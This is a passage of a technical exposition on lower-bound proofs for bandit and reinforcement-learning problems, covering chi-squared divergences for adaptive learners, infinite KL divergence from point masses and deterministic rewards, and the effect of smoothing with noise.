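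The KL divergence of the mixture is also small, at most log(1 + χ²) = 0.094 by the chain of inequalities between divergences. Averaging the individual KL divergences gives a weaker bound of 2.3.

### Why expected counts are not enough for chi-squared

Chi-squared and Rényi divergences are much rarer in proofs about learners that choose their own data. KL averages the logarithm of a history's likelihood ratio, which is a sum, so only the expected action counts matter. Chi-squared averages a product, so it also depends on how the counts vary around their means.

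The χ² and order-2 Rényi divergences of the history cannot be computed from expected play counts alone. Suppose only one arm is informative, with normal rewards of variance 1 whose mean is 0.1 in P and 0 in Q. One policy plays this arm in exactly 500 of 1,000 rounds. Another flips a coin at the start and plays it in every round or never. Both play it 500 times on average, and the KL divergence of the history is 2.5 for both. But χ²(P‖Q) is exp(500 × 0.01) − 1 = 147 for the first policy and ½(exp(1,000 × 0.01) − 1), or about 11,000, for the second. The order-2 Rényi divergences, which are log(1 + χ²), are 5.0 and 9.3.

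There is an exact formula, but it involves a third environment. Let P_a and Q_a be the reward distributions of arm a, and let χ²_a be the chi-squared divergence between them.

1. To compute 1 + χ²(P‖Q), take the probability of each history under Q, multiply it by the square of the likelihood ratio, and sum over histories.
2. In a round where the learner plays arm a and sees x, the environment's factor becomes P_a(x)²/Q_a(x). Summed over x, this equals 1 + χ²_a, so the factor is (1 + χ²_a) times the probability of x under a new distribution R_a.
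3. The policy's own factors do not change. What remains is an average over histories in the environment where arm a has reward distribution R_a:

**1 + χ²(P‖Q) = E_R[Π_a (1 + χ²_a)^(N_a(T))].**

The Rényi divergences of other orders have similar formulas, each with its own third environment. For normal rewards whose mean is 0 in Q and μ in P, the mean in R is 2μ. A good learner plays the arm even more often in R than in P, so a limit on how often it plays the arm in the base environment does not help. The only bound that holds for every policy replaces each factor with its largest possible value, which gives (1 + χ²_max)^T, where χ²_max is the largest χ²_a of any arm.

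For K arms, this loses the factor √K. If one arm has mean ε and the others have mean 0, the worst-case product is exp(Tε²). To keep it bounded, ε must be of order 1/√T, so the regret bound is of order √T for any K.

Limiting the number of plays repairs the proof but gives a weaker bound than KL does. Koehler uses Markov's inequality to show that, in the base environment, the learner plays some arm j at least 4T/K times with probability at most ¼. If we stop recording the history as soon as arm j reaches that number of plays, the count cannot exceed 4T/K, so the chi-squared divergence of the shortened history is at most exp(4ε²T/K) − 1. With ε = √(K/(20T)), the total variation is at most 0.235, so the learner reaches the limit in environment j with probability at most 0.485. The regret bound is then again of order √(KT). With 100 arms and T = 10,000, it is 110, compared with 490 from KL and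 Pinsker's inequality.

### Choosing where to look

The mixture argument above relies on the observer seeing all 1,000 values equally well. An observer who can choose what to examine next avoids most of the difficulty.

Suppose each sample from a coordinate is normal with variance 1. The mean is 0, except that one unknown coordinate may have mean 0.1. A passive observer who samples every coordinate 460 times is in the same position as before, since 460 × 0.1² is about ln 100, and has an error sum of at least 0.84.

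An active observer can run one of Abraham Wald's sequential tests on each coordinate in turn. It moves on when the likelihood ratio in favour of a shift falls below 1/10, and it stops and reports a shift if the ratio rises above 100,000.

- A coordinate with no shift loses 0.005 of log likelihood ratio per look on average, so falling by log 10 takes about 470 looks. The total is almost the same as for the passive observer.
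- The ratio of the shifted coordinate falls below 1/10 with probability at most 0.1.
- The ratio of a given unshifted coordinate ever reaches 100,000 with probability at most 0.00001, which makes at most 0.01 for all 1,000 together.

The error sum is at most 0.11. The active observer succeeds because it stops observing most coordinates early and saves its observations for the few that seem promising.

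In the double sum for the mixture, pairs of different coordinates still contribute exactly 1. But a coordinate paired with itself now contributes the average of exp(0.01 × N_i), where N_i is the number of looks at coordinate i in an environment with twice the shift. For the passive observer, N_i is fixed at 460 and the contribution is 100. An observer free to direct even a tenth of its looks at one promising coordinate could raise the contribution to exp(460), which would make the chi-squared bound vacuous.

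The KL divergence still gives a bound for the active observer. To keep both error probabilities at or below 0.1, the observer needs a KL divergence of at least log 2.5 for every possible alternative, so it must look at each coordinate at least 183 times on average when there is no shift. The total number of looks required is therefore proportional to the number of coordinates, d, without the additional factor of log d that a passive observer needs.

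Some problems combine both kinds of difficulty. In *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025) study a learner who hears recommendations from N experts before choosing one of K arms, and whose regret is measured against the best expert. They divide the experts into k batches of n, where k is about K/2. Each batch has its own two arms, one right and one wrong in every round. All the experts guess at random, except that one may be right with probability ½ + ε.

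Within a batch, the learner is passive. One play of either arm reveals which arm was right, and the learner can check this against all n recommendations at once. The mixture argument therefore applies. Pairs of different experts contribute 1 and each expert paired with itself contributes (1 + 4ε²)^T, so the KL divergence of the mixture is at most

log(1 + ((1 + 4ε²)^T − 1)/n).

With n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and T = 100, this is 0.048, while the KL divergence for any one known expert is 2.0. Chase and colleagues deduce that a learner that must be right with probability 0.95 needs at least log(n/10)/(8ε²) rounds on average, or 58 in this example, to establish that a batch contains no good expert.

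The learner chooses which batch to play, so the proof returns to counting the expected rounds spent on each one. If a learner could search all k batches quickly, it would spend few rounds on at least one of them. A learner facing only that batch could then simulate the others and finish faster than the bound for one batch allows, which is a contradiction. The simulation is valid because the experts in each batch repeat their recommendations until the learner plays one of that batch's arms, so unplayed batches reveal nothing new. The search therefore takes at least k log(n/10)/(20ε²) rounds, or 230 with ten batches.

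If ε is chosen so that the search lasts longer than T rounds, the regret is at least of order √(TK log(N/K)). This lower bound matches an upper bound that Satyen Kale proved in 2014 and disproves a conjecture that a smaller rate was possible. The logarithm comes from the mixture of experts within a batch, and the factor K arises because the learner must divide its rounds among the batches.

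## When the divergence is infinite: point masses and deterministic environments

In the lower-bound proofs so far, any outcome that can occur in one environment can also occur in the others, so every KL divergence is finite. If an action has a possible outcome in one environment that never occurs in another, the KL divergence can be infinite, and a proof that relies on it gives a lower bound of zero. This bound is nearly tight in some problems, because one observation is enough to identify the environment, but in others every learner must incur large regret and the proof fails to show it.

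### A single impossible outcome

Suppose that P gives some value v a positive probability p and Q gives it probability zero. The effect on each divergence is as follows:

- In KL(P‖Q), the term for v is p log(p/0), which is infinite. The other terms cannot cancel it, because they sum to at least −1/e.
- In chi-squared, the term is p²/0, which is also infinite.
- In a Rényi divergence of order above 1, the term is p^α/0^(α−1), again infinite. Since order 1 is KL, every order from 1 upwards is infinite.
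- In a Rényi divergence of order between 0 and 1, the term is p^α × 0^(1−α) = 0. The divergence stays finite unless P and Q have no outcome in common.
- In total variation and squared Hellinger distance, v contributes only p/2.

Lecture slides from the University of Oxford define KL(P‖Q) to be infinite whenever P is not absolutely continuous with respect to Q.

Point masses don't cause an infinite divergence when both distributions have them at the same points. For example, a coin flip that gives a reward of 0 or 1 has a distribution made up of two point masses, and the KL divergence between a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.6 and one that gives 1 with probability 0.4 is 0.081.

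KL divergence depends on the order of the distributions. Suppose that Q always gives a reward of 0, while P gives 0 with probability 0.99 and 1 with probability 0.01. The total variation is 0.01 and the squared Hellinger distance is 0.005, yet KL(P‖Q) is infinite. KL(Q‖P) is only −log 0.99, or about 0.01, because P can also produce everything Q can. With 100 samples, the best test fails only if no 1 appears, so its error sum is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality gives a lower bound on this sum of zero with KL(P‖Q) and 0.183 with KL(Q‖P). Total variation is symmetric, so a proof may use whichever order gives a finite divergence. Swapping the order does not help if each distribution has a point mass that the other lacks.

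Van Erven and Harremoës warn that averaging over Q can hide an infinite divergence. In their example, P gives two outcomes probability ½ each and Q always produces the first. Under Q, the likelihood ratio of P to Q always equals ½, so its variance is 0, although the chi-squared divergence is infinite. The average leaves out the second outcome because Q never produces it. Describing chi-squared as the variance of this ratio therefore requires P to be absolutely continuous with respect to Q.

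Chi-squared can also be infinite when there are no point masses. Let P and Q be normal with mean 0, with variance 2 for P and 1 for Q. The exponents in P(x)²/Q(x) cancel, leaving the constant 0.1995, whose integral over the whole line is infinite. This happens because Q is far smaller than P in the tails. The general formula that van Erven and Harremoës quote for normal distributions gives a finite D_α(P‖Q) for every order α below 2 and an infinite one from 2 upwards. KL is only 0.153 and total variation is 0.166, so the two distributions are hard to tell apart from one sample. With P and Q swapped, χ²(Q‖P) is 0.155.

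### How one action affects the whole history

If one arm's KL divergence is infinite and the learner plays that arm with positive probability, then the KL divergence of the whole history is also infinite, by the divergence decomposition. The Bretagnolle-Huber bound is then ½ exp(−∞) = 0, and Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound either.

Suppose two environments differ only in arm a, which always pays 0 in one and always pays 1 in the other. A learner plays arm a in the first round with probability 0.001 and otherwise never plays it. The KL divergence between the distributions of the learner's history in the two environments is infinite, but with probability 0.999 the learner sees nothing that distinguishes them.

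Total variation handles this correctly. Let A be the event that the learner plays arm a at least once.

1. A history outside A has the same probability in both environments, because no factor in it comes from arm a.
2. The probability of A is therefore also the same in both.
3. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q. Only histories in A contribute, and they contribute at most ½(P(A) + Q(A)) = P(A).

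Hence, for environments that differ only in arm a,

**TV(P, Q) ≤ probability that the learner ever plays arm a.**

In the example this gives 0.001, so every test based on the history has an error sum of at least 0.999.

### Exact payments that settle the question

A bandit has two arms, one that always pays 0.5 and one that always pays 0.5 + ε. The left arm pays more in environment L, and the right arm pays more in environment R. The learner knows the two amounts but not which arm pays which. For each arm, the KL divergence between its reward distributions in L and R is infinite in both directions.

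One pull of either arm identifies the environment, however small ε is. Before that pull the learner has no information, so its first-round regrets in the two environments sum to ε. From the second round on, it can always play the better arm. The smallest possible sum of regrets is therefore ε at every horizon.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 10,000, that sum is 0.01. If the payments also had normal noise with variance 1, the two-environment regret inequality would give a lower bound of 50 × 0.617, or about 31. Without that noise, the KL proof gives a bound of zero, which is nearly right, and no better proof could give a bound that grows with T.

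### Rare exact payments

Now suppose that the reward only rarely takes a fixed value. Under P, the reward is 0 with probability η, and otherwise it is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Under Q, the fixed value and the normal mean are both Δ instead of 0. Each distribution has a point mass that the other lacks, so the KL divergence is infinite in both directions for every η above 0.

The point masses never coincide, so they contribute nothing to the overlap Σ √(PQ). The normal parts contribute (1 − η) exp(−Δ²/8). Overlaps multiply over independent samples, and therefore

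**1 − H²(Pⁿ, Qⁿ) = (1 − η)ⁿ exp(−nΔ²/8).**

If any of the n samples comes from a point mass, the best test identifies the environment without error. Otherwise, it has n normal samples. The sum of its error probabilities is therefore (1 − η)ⁿ times the sum for n normal samples alone. The table uses η = 0.001 and Δ = 0.1.

| Samples | Chance of no exact payment | Exact error sum | Hellinger bound | KL bound |
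|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.558 | 0.398 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.670 | 0.213 | 0.086 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0 |

To get a regret bound from this, let arm 1 give a reward of exactly Δ/2 in both environments, and let arm 2 have distribution P in the first and Q in the second. Arm 1 is better by 0.05 in the first environment and worse by 0.05 in the second. The error sums in the table apply because seeing all T rewards of arm 2 in advance could only help the learner. At T = 100, the regrets in the two environments sum to at least 2.5 × 0.558, or about 1.4, so the KL bound is zero only because of a weakness in the proof.

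The infinite divergence matters more for larger T, because a learner can play arm 2 until it returns exactly 0 or exactly Δ, which takes 1/η = 1,000 plays on average. Its regret is then at most 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, however long the horizon. But until T reaches about 1/η, these exact rewards are too rare to rely on. With Δ = 1/√T, the chance of seeing none in T samples is still about 0.37 at T = 1/η. The lower bound therefore grows like √T up to that point, as it does for purely normal rewards. If we remove or smooth the point masses, KL also gives a bound of this kind.

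### One paying arm among a hundred

A problem with deterministic rewards can also be hard because the learner does not know which arm to try. Suppose that one of 100 arms always gives a reward of 1 and the other 99 always give 0. Let the base environment be the one where all 100 arms give 0. Each of the 100 possible environments differs from the base in one arm, and the KL divergence between that arm's two reward distributions is infinite in both orders.

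In the base environment, a learner can try at most 25 of the 100 arms in 25 pulls, so the probability that it pulls a given arm, averaged over the arms, is at most 0.25. Until the learner pulls the rewarding arm, its history is the same as in the base environment. The learner therefore finds the rewarding arm within 25 pulls with probability at most 0.25, averaged over that arm's possible positions.

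The same count bounds the regret. Averaged over which arm pays, the learner plays the paying arm in round t with probability at most t/100, so its expected loss in that round is at least 1 − t/100. These losses sum to 49.5 over 100 rounds. A learner that tries the arms in random order and stays with the one that pays has exactly this expected regret over any horizon of at least 100 rounds.

*Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster et al., 2024) extends Fano's inequality to learners that choose their own data, and allows any f-divergence in place of KL. With total variation, its theorem gives the exact answer here, for example when the learner must identify the arm that gives the reward after 25 pulls.

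1. In the base environment, its answer matches a randomly chosen arm with probability 0.01.
2. The total variation between the base environment and each alternative is at most the probability of pulling the changed arm, which averages at most 0.25.
3. The probability of a correct answer is therefore at most 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26.

A learner that pulls 25 different arms and, if none gives a reward, guesses one of the other 75 succeeds with probability 0.25 + 0.75/75, which is also 0.26.

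### Information that arrives after the choice

The heaven-and-hell example has the same infinite divergence, but the learner learns which environment it is in only after making a choice it cannot reverse, so its regrets in the two environments still sum to T.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls an action with irrevocable consequences a "trap". It measures success using discounted losses, so later rounds count for less. A class of environments is learnable if some family of policies has regret that tends to zero in every environment as discounting weakens. A class containing both versions of the trap is not learnable. As a rule of thumb, a class is learnable if no mistake made over a short period increases the loss too much in any of its environments.

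A bound for traps follows from treating the choice as a test. Suppose that the learner makes one irreversible choice in round τ and a wrong choice costs C. Let P_τ and Q_τ be the distributions of the history before that round. Then

**regret in one environment + regret in the other ≥ C (1 − TV(P_τ, Q_τ)).**

Suppose that before choosing a direction, the learner sees ten flips of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 if heaven is on the left and 0.4 if it is on the right. The learner then spends 1,000 rounds in heaven, where the reward is 1 per round, or in hell, where it is 0. The total variation distance between the two distributions of the ten flips is 0.467, so the learner's regrets in the two environments sum to at least 1,000 × (1 − 0.467) = 533. A learner that goes left if most of the flips are heads, and right otherwise, attains this bound.

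The KL divergence of the full history is infinite, because the first reward after the choice reveals the environment. The KL divergence of the ten flips before the choice is only 0.81. With that value, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 363 and Bretagnolle-Huber gives 222. KL divergence can therefore still give a useful result, but the proof must compare only what the learner has seen by the time it makes the choice that loses reward.

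### The Lai-Robbins constant and deterministic processes

The Lai-Robbins lower bound of (log T)/d_a on the number of plays of a suboptimal arm is zero if every distribution with a better mean is at infinite KL divergence from the true one.

Suppose three arms pay exactly 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. If the learner knows that each arm's payoff never changes, it can pull each arm once to find the best one. Its regret is then at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 at every horizon, so a logarithmic lower bound would be false.

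The regret bound depends on which reward distributions the learner considers possible. Suppose the actual rewards are the same as before, but the learner knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. For all it knows, the arm that pays 0.4 could pay 0.4 with probability just under 2/3 and 1 otherwise, which would make its mean slightly higher than 0.6. The true distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to this alternative, and the KL divergence is log 1.5 ≈ 0.405. For the arm that pays 0.5, the divergence is log 1.25 ≈ 0.223. At T = 10,000, a consistent learner must play the two arms about 23 and 41 times to leading order, with a total regret of about 8.7. It needs the extra plays to rule out a large payment that it has not yet seen.

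The constant can also be zero when the learner incurs a large fixed regret, because it only measures regret that grows with log T. In the example with rare exact payments, the learner may need about 1,000 plays before it sees one. In the example with a hundred arms, the search adds 49.5 to the regret on average.

Deterministic decision processes raise the same issue. *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (Tranos and Proutiere, 2021) studies Markov decision processes in which each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, but the rewards are random. Such a process is a graph with states as points and actions as arrows. A policy that fixes one action for each state eventually repeats a cycle, and the best policy follows the cycle with the highest average reward.

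When transitions are deterministic, the next state's distribution is a point mass, so an alternative process in which an action leads to a different state has infinite KL divergence from the true one. Tranos and Proutiere therefore admit only alternatives with respect to which the true process is absolutely continuous. (Their formula has this direction, which KL needs, but the accompanying sentence reverses it.) Within their class, this leaves alternatives with the same transitions and different reward distributions. As in Boone and Maillard's bound, the alternatives must also agree with the true process on its best cycle and share no optimal policy with it.

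The resulting lower bound has the same form as the Graves-Lai problem, with a navigation constraint added. When no two cycles share an action, the problem separates into one calculation per cycle. Suppose the best cycle has an average reward of 0.6 and another cycle consists of two actions that each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise.

- The hardest alternative raises both probabilities to 0.6, which has a KL divergence of 2 × 0.0811 = 0.162 per lap.
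- A consistent learner must therefore complete about 6.2 log T laps.
- Each lap loses 0.4, so the regret is at least 2.47 log T to leading order.

A single bandit arm with the same probabilities has the same constant. Tranos and Proutiere conclude that moving through a deterministic process need not add to the regret.

That conclusion is about the coefficient of log T. Excluding alternatives with different transitions is justified in the limit, since trying every action once in every state reveals the whole graph. With S states and A actions, each of the SA tries may need up to S − 1 steps of travel first, so this can take up to S²A steps. For 100 states and two actions, that bound is 20,000 steps, while log T is 9.2 at T = 10,000. The exclusion therefore leaves out the regret from learning the transitions, which can exceed the log T term at practical horizons.

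### Learning with and without noise

An exact reward can have unlimited digits, so it can convey any amount of information. This makes noise-free bandits harder to classify than noisy ones. *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable* (Hanneke and Yang, 2023) considers a known class of reward functions, one of which gives the exact reward of every arm. It defines the class as learnable if, for every ε, a bounded number of pulls is enough to find an arm within ε of the best. It proves that a class is learnable exactly when regret can be guaranteed to grow more slowly than T.

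Hanneke and Yang construct a class whose learnability the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove. Some arms have exact rewards that encode random samples from an unknown distribution, which lets them transfer an earlier undecidability result from a different learning problem. A single pull reveals much less when every reward is either 0 or 1. For that case, they characterise the number of pulls needed using a measure related to the teaching dimension, which is the number of examples needed to identify a function within a class.

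*On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) describes a class of bandit problems in which the reward of arm 0 reveals which of infinitely many other arms is the best. One noise-free pull of arm 0 is enough to identify that arm, but with normal noise of any positive variance, no fixed number of pulls is enough.

For example, suppose that arm n gives a reward of 1, arm 0 gives 1/(2n), and all other arms give 0. If n is 1,000, arm 0 gives 0.0005, and if n is 1,001, it gives about 0.0000005 less. Without noise, the KL divergence between these two cases is infinite, and the learner can calculate n from a single pull of arm 0. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, each pull of arm 0 contributes only about 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ to the divergence, so reaching a total of 1 would take about 80 billion pulls. Trying arms 1, 2, 3 and so on in turn is much faster, but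 the number of pulls this takes grows with n, which has no upper limit.

When the number of arms and reward functions is finite, sufficiently small noise does no harm. Brukhim and colleagues prove this by rounding each observed reward to the nearest possible value and then using the best noise-free algorithm. If the only possible rewards are 0.5 and 0.6 and one noise-free pull is enough, their result guarantees that noise with a standard deviation below 0.026 adds at most 0.05 to the failure probability. At a standard deviation of 0.026, the KL divergence of one pull is 7.4, and the Bretagnolle-Huber lower bound on the error sum is 0.0003, while the exact error sum is 0.055. As the noise shrinks, the bound falls smoothly to zero and the problem becomes correspondingly easy.

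They also find how the transition depends on K in a related class with K ordinary arms and one informative arm. When the noise variance is below about K^(−2/3), up to constant and logarithmic factors, one pull is enough for an error probability of at most ¼. Above roughly that level, the number of pulls grows like K^(2/3) times the variance, or 100 times the variance when K = 1,000. The best strategy at high noise uses the informative arm to narrow the search and then tests the remaining candidates.

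A learner may be unable to use the information in its data efficiently. Brukhim and colleagues construct a noise-free class in which two queries are enough to identify the best arm, but no polynomial-time algorithm can do so unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The exact reward of the first arm encodes a logical formula. An assignment that satisfies the formula identifies the second arm to pull, and that arm's reward identifies the best one. KL is infinite between environments with different formulas, but divergences don't account for how hard it is to compute a satisfying assignment.

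Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits*, characterise learnability under arbitrary bounded noise using the generalised maximin volume, a quantity from their earlier work. Suppose a learner draws one arm from a probability distribution chosen before seeing any rewards. The volume γ is the highest probability the learner can guarantee, in every environment of the class, of drawing an arm within α of the best. The class is learnable exactly when γ is positive for every α > 0.

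When one arm in a hundred gives a reward, γ is 0.01. When one arm among infinitely many does, γ is 0, because any distribution over the arms gives some of them arbitrarily little probability. That class is not learnable, even though its rewards are noise-free and the KL divergence to every alternative is infinite. The class with the informative arm also has γ = 0, but one noise-free pull of that arm solves it. The volume γ describes what is possible when noise can hide the details of a reward.

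Hanneke and Wang's proof that γ must be positive does not use KL divergence, and it applies to the example with K arms, only one of which gives a reward.

1. Suppose that after T pulls a learner names the paying arm with probability at least ½, whichever arm it is.
2. Run the same learner but replace each reward with a fair coin flip that gives 0 or 1. For any position of the paying arm, the flips match all the rewards it would have produced with probability 2^(−T).
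3. When they match, the learner behaves exactly as it would in that environment. With coin-flip rewards, it therefore names each arm with probability at least 2^(−T−1).
4. The learner names only one arm, so K × 2^(−T−1) is at most 1. Hence T ≥ log₂ K − 1.

For K = 100 the lower bound is six pulls, while the learner needs 49. The bound is positive because every reward sequence that an environment can produce is also possible under fair coin flips. In general, the lower bound on the number of pulls grows like log(1/γ) and the upper bound grows like 1/γ, so the gap between them is exponential.

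The 2026 paper extends the result to an adversary who may choose a different reward function in each round. Regret is then measured against the best single arm in hindsight, and the class is learnable exactly when the volume is positive for all averages of its functions. Suppose that arms are points between 0 and 1 and each function gives a reward of 1 on half of the interval and 0 on the other half. A random arm is optimal with probability ½, so the class is learnable if the function never changes. But an adversary can switch at random between two functions that both give 1 at a single secret point and opposite rewards everywhere else. The secret point then always gives 1, while every other arm averages ½. The learner must search infinitely many arms for the secret point, even though each function's rewards are deterministic.

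### Training in one environment and performing in another

Another ratio can be infinite in reinforcement learning, with the opposite consequence for the learner. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, study an agent that gathers data in a training environment but must do well under the worst transition rules close to those of training. Their supremal visitation ratio, C, is the largest value, over all policies, steps and states, of

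(probability of visiting the state under the worst-case rules) / (probability of visiting it in training).

A large ratio means that a state matters after deployment but rarely appears in training. If the ratio is infinite, a state that never appears in training can occur in the worst-case environment, so the data contain nothing about what to do there.

The worst-case rules must lie within a chosen divergence of the training rules, but they may still make some outcomes far more likely than they were in training. With total variation, a shift of size 0.05 can move probability 0.05 to a state that training never reaches. A finite KL bound rules out this shift, because its KL divergence is infinite, but allows very large increases from small positive probabilities. For example, raising a probability from 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) to 0.05 multiplies it by more than 52,000, yet the KL divergence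 is only 0.495.

He et al. prove that over N episodes, any learner has regret of at least order √(CN) in some environment. They also construct environments with A actions and C = 2^(2A), where the regret is at least of order 2^A √N. With ten actions, C is about a million and √C is 1,024. These environments have a critical state that is exponentially rare in training but has a constant probability under the worst-case rules. A wrong action there adds a constant amount of regret per episode, and the agent needs exponentially many training episodes to learn the right one.

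Suppose that two candidate environments differ only at the critical state, and that each visit to it adds 0.1 to the KL divergence between their training histories. If the state appears in one training episode in a million, then by the divergence decomposition, a million episodes add only 0.1. If it never appears, the divergence is zero, so the agent cannot distinguish the candidates.

Earlier work avoided the problem by assuming failure states, which give no reward and which the agent can never leave. When closeness is measured by total variation, the worst-case rules then move probability towards the failure states and never make any other state more likely than in training. The agent's decisions in failure states don't matter. He et al. replace this assumption with a bound on C. Their algorithm works with total variation, KL and chi-squared, and its regret matches the lower bound in its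 dependence on C and N, up to logarithmic factors. For the KL version with a fixed limit on the shift, they also assume that every transition possible in training has at least some minimum probability.

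## Smoothing the distributions, and what a smoothed bound proves

Spreading both distributions out a little makes an infinite divergence finite. A proof that failed because the divergence was infinite then gives a lower bound, but the bound is for the smoothed problem, which can be much harder than the original.

### Adding Gaussian noise

Write P_σ for the distribution of X + σZ, where X has distribution P and Z is an independent standard normal variable. A point mass at a becomes a normal distribution with mean a and variance σ². For point masses at a and b, this gives

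**KL(P_σ‖Q_σ) = (a − b)²/(2σ²).**

*Spread Divergence* (2018) introduces the method with this example. The smoothed divergence falls steadily to zero as b approaches a, whereas the KL divergence between the point masses themselves is zero when a = b and infinite otherwise. *A Discrete-Time Variational Objective for Degenerate Diffusion and Equivalence to Flow Matching* (2026), which uses the same noise, explains why smoothing never makes two different distributions identical. A Fourier transform turns the smoothing into multiplication by a function that is never zero, so dividing by that function recovers the original distribution.

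Both distributions need the noise. If only Q has it, the point mass in P still makes KL(P‖Q_σ) infinite.

For general distributions, the bound uses the 2-Wasserstein distance W₂. Its square is the smallest possible average of (X − Y)² over all ways of drawing X from P and Y from Q together. *Generalization Bounds via Convex Analysis* (2022) states that

**KL(P_σ‖Q_σ) ≤ W₂(P, Q)²/(2σ²).**

The proof is short:

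1. Draw X and Y together in any way that gives X the distribution P and Y the distribution Q.
2. Show an observer the pair (X, Y) and one noisy value, centred on X in the first case and on Y in the second. The KL divergence between the two cases is the average of (X − Y)²/(2σ²).
3. Now hide the pair. The noisy value alone has distribution P_σ in the first case and Q_σ in the second, and by the data-processing inequality the divergence cannot have increased.
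4. Choose the joint draw with the smallest average.

*Shifted Composition I* (Altschuler and Chewi, 2023) uses a similar step for random processes to turn a bound for two fixed starting points into a bound for two random ones.

Suppose Q always gives reward 0, while P gives 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Then W₂² is 0.01, and with σ = 0.1 the smoothed KL divergence is at most 0.5. Its actual value is 0.44, which is large for two distributions whose total variation distance is 0.01. The smoothed chi-squared divergence is about 3 × 10³⁹.

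Chi-squared can even remain infinite after smoothing. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) points out that when the tails are no heavier than normal ones, Gaussian smoothing guarantees a finite KL divergence but not a finite chi-squared divergence. For example, let Q always give 0 and let P be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Smoothing with σ = 1 makes Q normal with variance 1 and P normal with variance 2. This is the pair from the previous section, which has a KL divergence of 0.153 and an infinite chi-squared divergence.

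### Mixing in a uniform distribution

If there are only k possible outcomes, a proof can mix in the uniform distribution with a small weight η:

Q_η(x) = (1 − η)Q(x) + η/k.

Every outcome now has probability at least η/k. The log likelihood ratio log(P/Q_η) therefore never exceeds log(k/η), and neither does its average:

**KL(P‖Q_η) ≤ log(k/η).**

The same cap holds if we mix P this way too. The method needs a finite list of outcomes, because a uniform density on an interval still gives every exact value probability zero.

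The table shows the effect of weakening each kind of smoothing. The noise column compares exact payments of 0.50 and 0.51. The mixing column compares two different certain outcomes with k = 2, with both distributions mixed.

| σ or η | KL with noise σ | KL with mixing weight η | Cap log(k/η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 2.65 | 3.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 5.24 | 5.30 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 7.59 | 7.60 |
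| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 9.90 | 9.90 |

Each tenfold reduction in σ multiplies the divergence by 100, while each tenfold reduction in η adds only about log 10, or 2.3. Both divergences grow without limit as the parameter shrinks, so the result depends on the value of σ or η chosen for the proof.

### The learner can add the noise itself

Suppose a proof shows that every learner has regret of at least B when its rewards carry Gaussian noise. A learner with exact rewards can do at least as well as one with noisy rewards:

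1. Take any policy designed for the noisy problem.
2. After each exact reward x, draw a noise value z and feed the policy x + z.
3. The policy receives exactly the data it would receive in the noisy environment, so its actions have the same distribution.
4. The noise has mean 0, so the gaps are the same in both problems, and therefore so is the regret.

Any guarantee for the noisy problem is thus available in the exact one:

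**minimax regret with exact data ≤ minimax regret with smoothed data.**

B is a lower bound on the right-hand side, so it does not bound the left-hand side. Mixing leads to the same conclusion with a small correction. The learner replaces each reward with a random outcome with probability η, which multiplies the gaps by 1 − η, so the exact minimax regret is at most the smoothed minimax regret divided by 1 − η.

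For the previous section's bandit with exact payments of 0.50 and 0.51, adding noise of standard deviation σ = 1 raised the bound given by the two-environment regret inequality to 31 at T = 10,000, about three thousand times the smallest possible sum of regrets without the noise. Reducing the noise does not fix the argument. The largest value the inequality gives at any horizon is about 66σ², which is 0.66 for σ = 0.1 and 0.0066 for σ = 0.01.

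The simulation works only if the noise changes just what the learner sees. Smoothing the transitions of a decision process changes the process itself and can make it easier. In the heaven-and-hell environment, a wrong first step adds 1,000 to the regret over 1,000 rounds. If the learner's location is redrawn at random with probability 0.01 in each round, the learner can leave hell, and the same mistake adds only about 100. A learner in the original environment cannot simulate this because it cannot leave hell.

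### A linear bandit whose noise vanishes

*Linear bandits with polylogarithmic minimax regret* (Lumbreras and Tomamichel, 2024) studies a problem whose exact and smoothed versions have very different regret. Each action is a point a on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and its mean reward is the inner product ⟨θ, a⟩, where θ is an unknown point on the same sphere. The mean reward is largest at a = θ. The noise variance is at most 1 − ⟨θ, a⟩², so it vanishes as a approaches θ. The model comes from quantum physics, where measurements become less random as they align more closely with an unknown pure state.

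A standard lower-bound proof compares two nearby values of θ and adds up the KL divergence per round. Here the variance can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no finite bound on the KL divergence holds for every policy. The problem is also easier than those where the standard proof works. Lumbreras and Tomamichel give an algorithm with regret of order d⁴ log³ T. In their simulations its regret grew like 1.86 log² T, compared with 0.88√(T log T) for LinUCB, a standard algorithm for linear bandits.

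Lumbreras and Tomamichel also add independent normal noise with a fixed standard deviation σ̃ to every reward. This makes the divergences finite, and they obtain a lower bound of σ̃d√T/100. Their proof omits a positive term that arises because the two candidate rewards have different variances. Including it replaces σ̃ with a multiple of σ̃² when σ̃ is small, but the bound still grows as √T. Any fixed amount of extra noise therefore makes √T regret unavoidable. The original problem has regret of order log³ T, so the lower bound proved with the added noise does not hold without it.

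### Classes that already contain the noisy environments

A lower bound proved for smoothed environments also holds for any class that contains them, since the worst case over a class is at least as bad as the worst case over any part of it. This is why so many proofs use normal rewards or rewards of 0 and 1. If a problem assumes only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, its class of environments includes coin flips, so a worst-case lower bound for coin flips applies to it.

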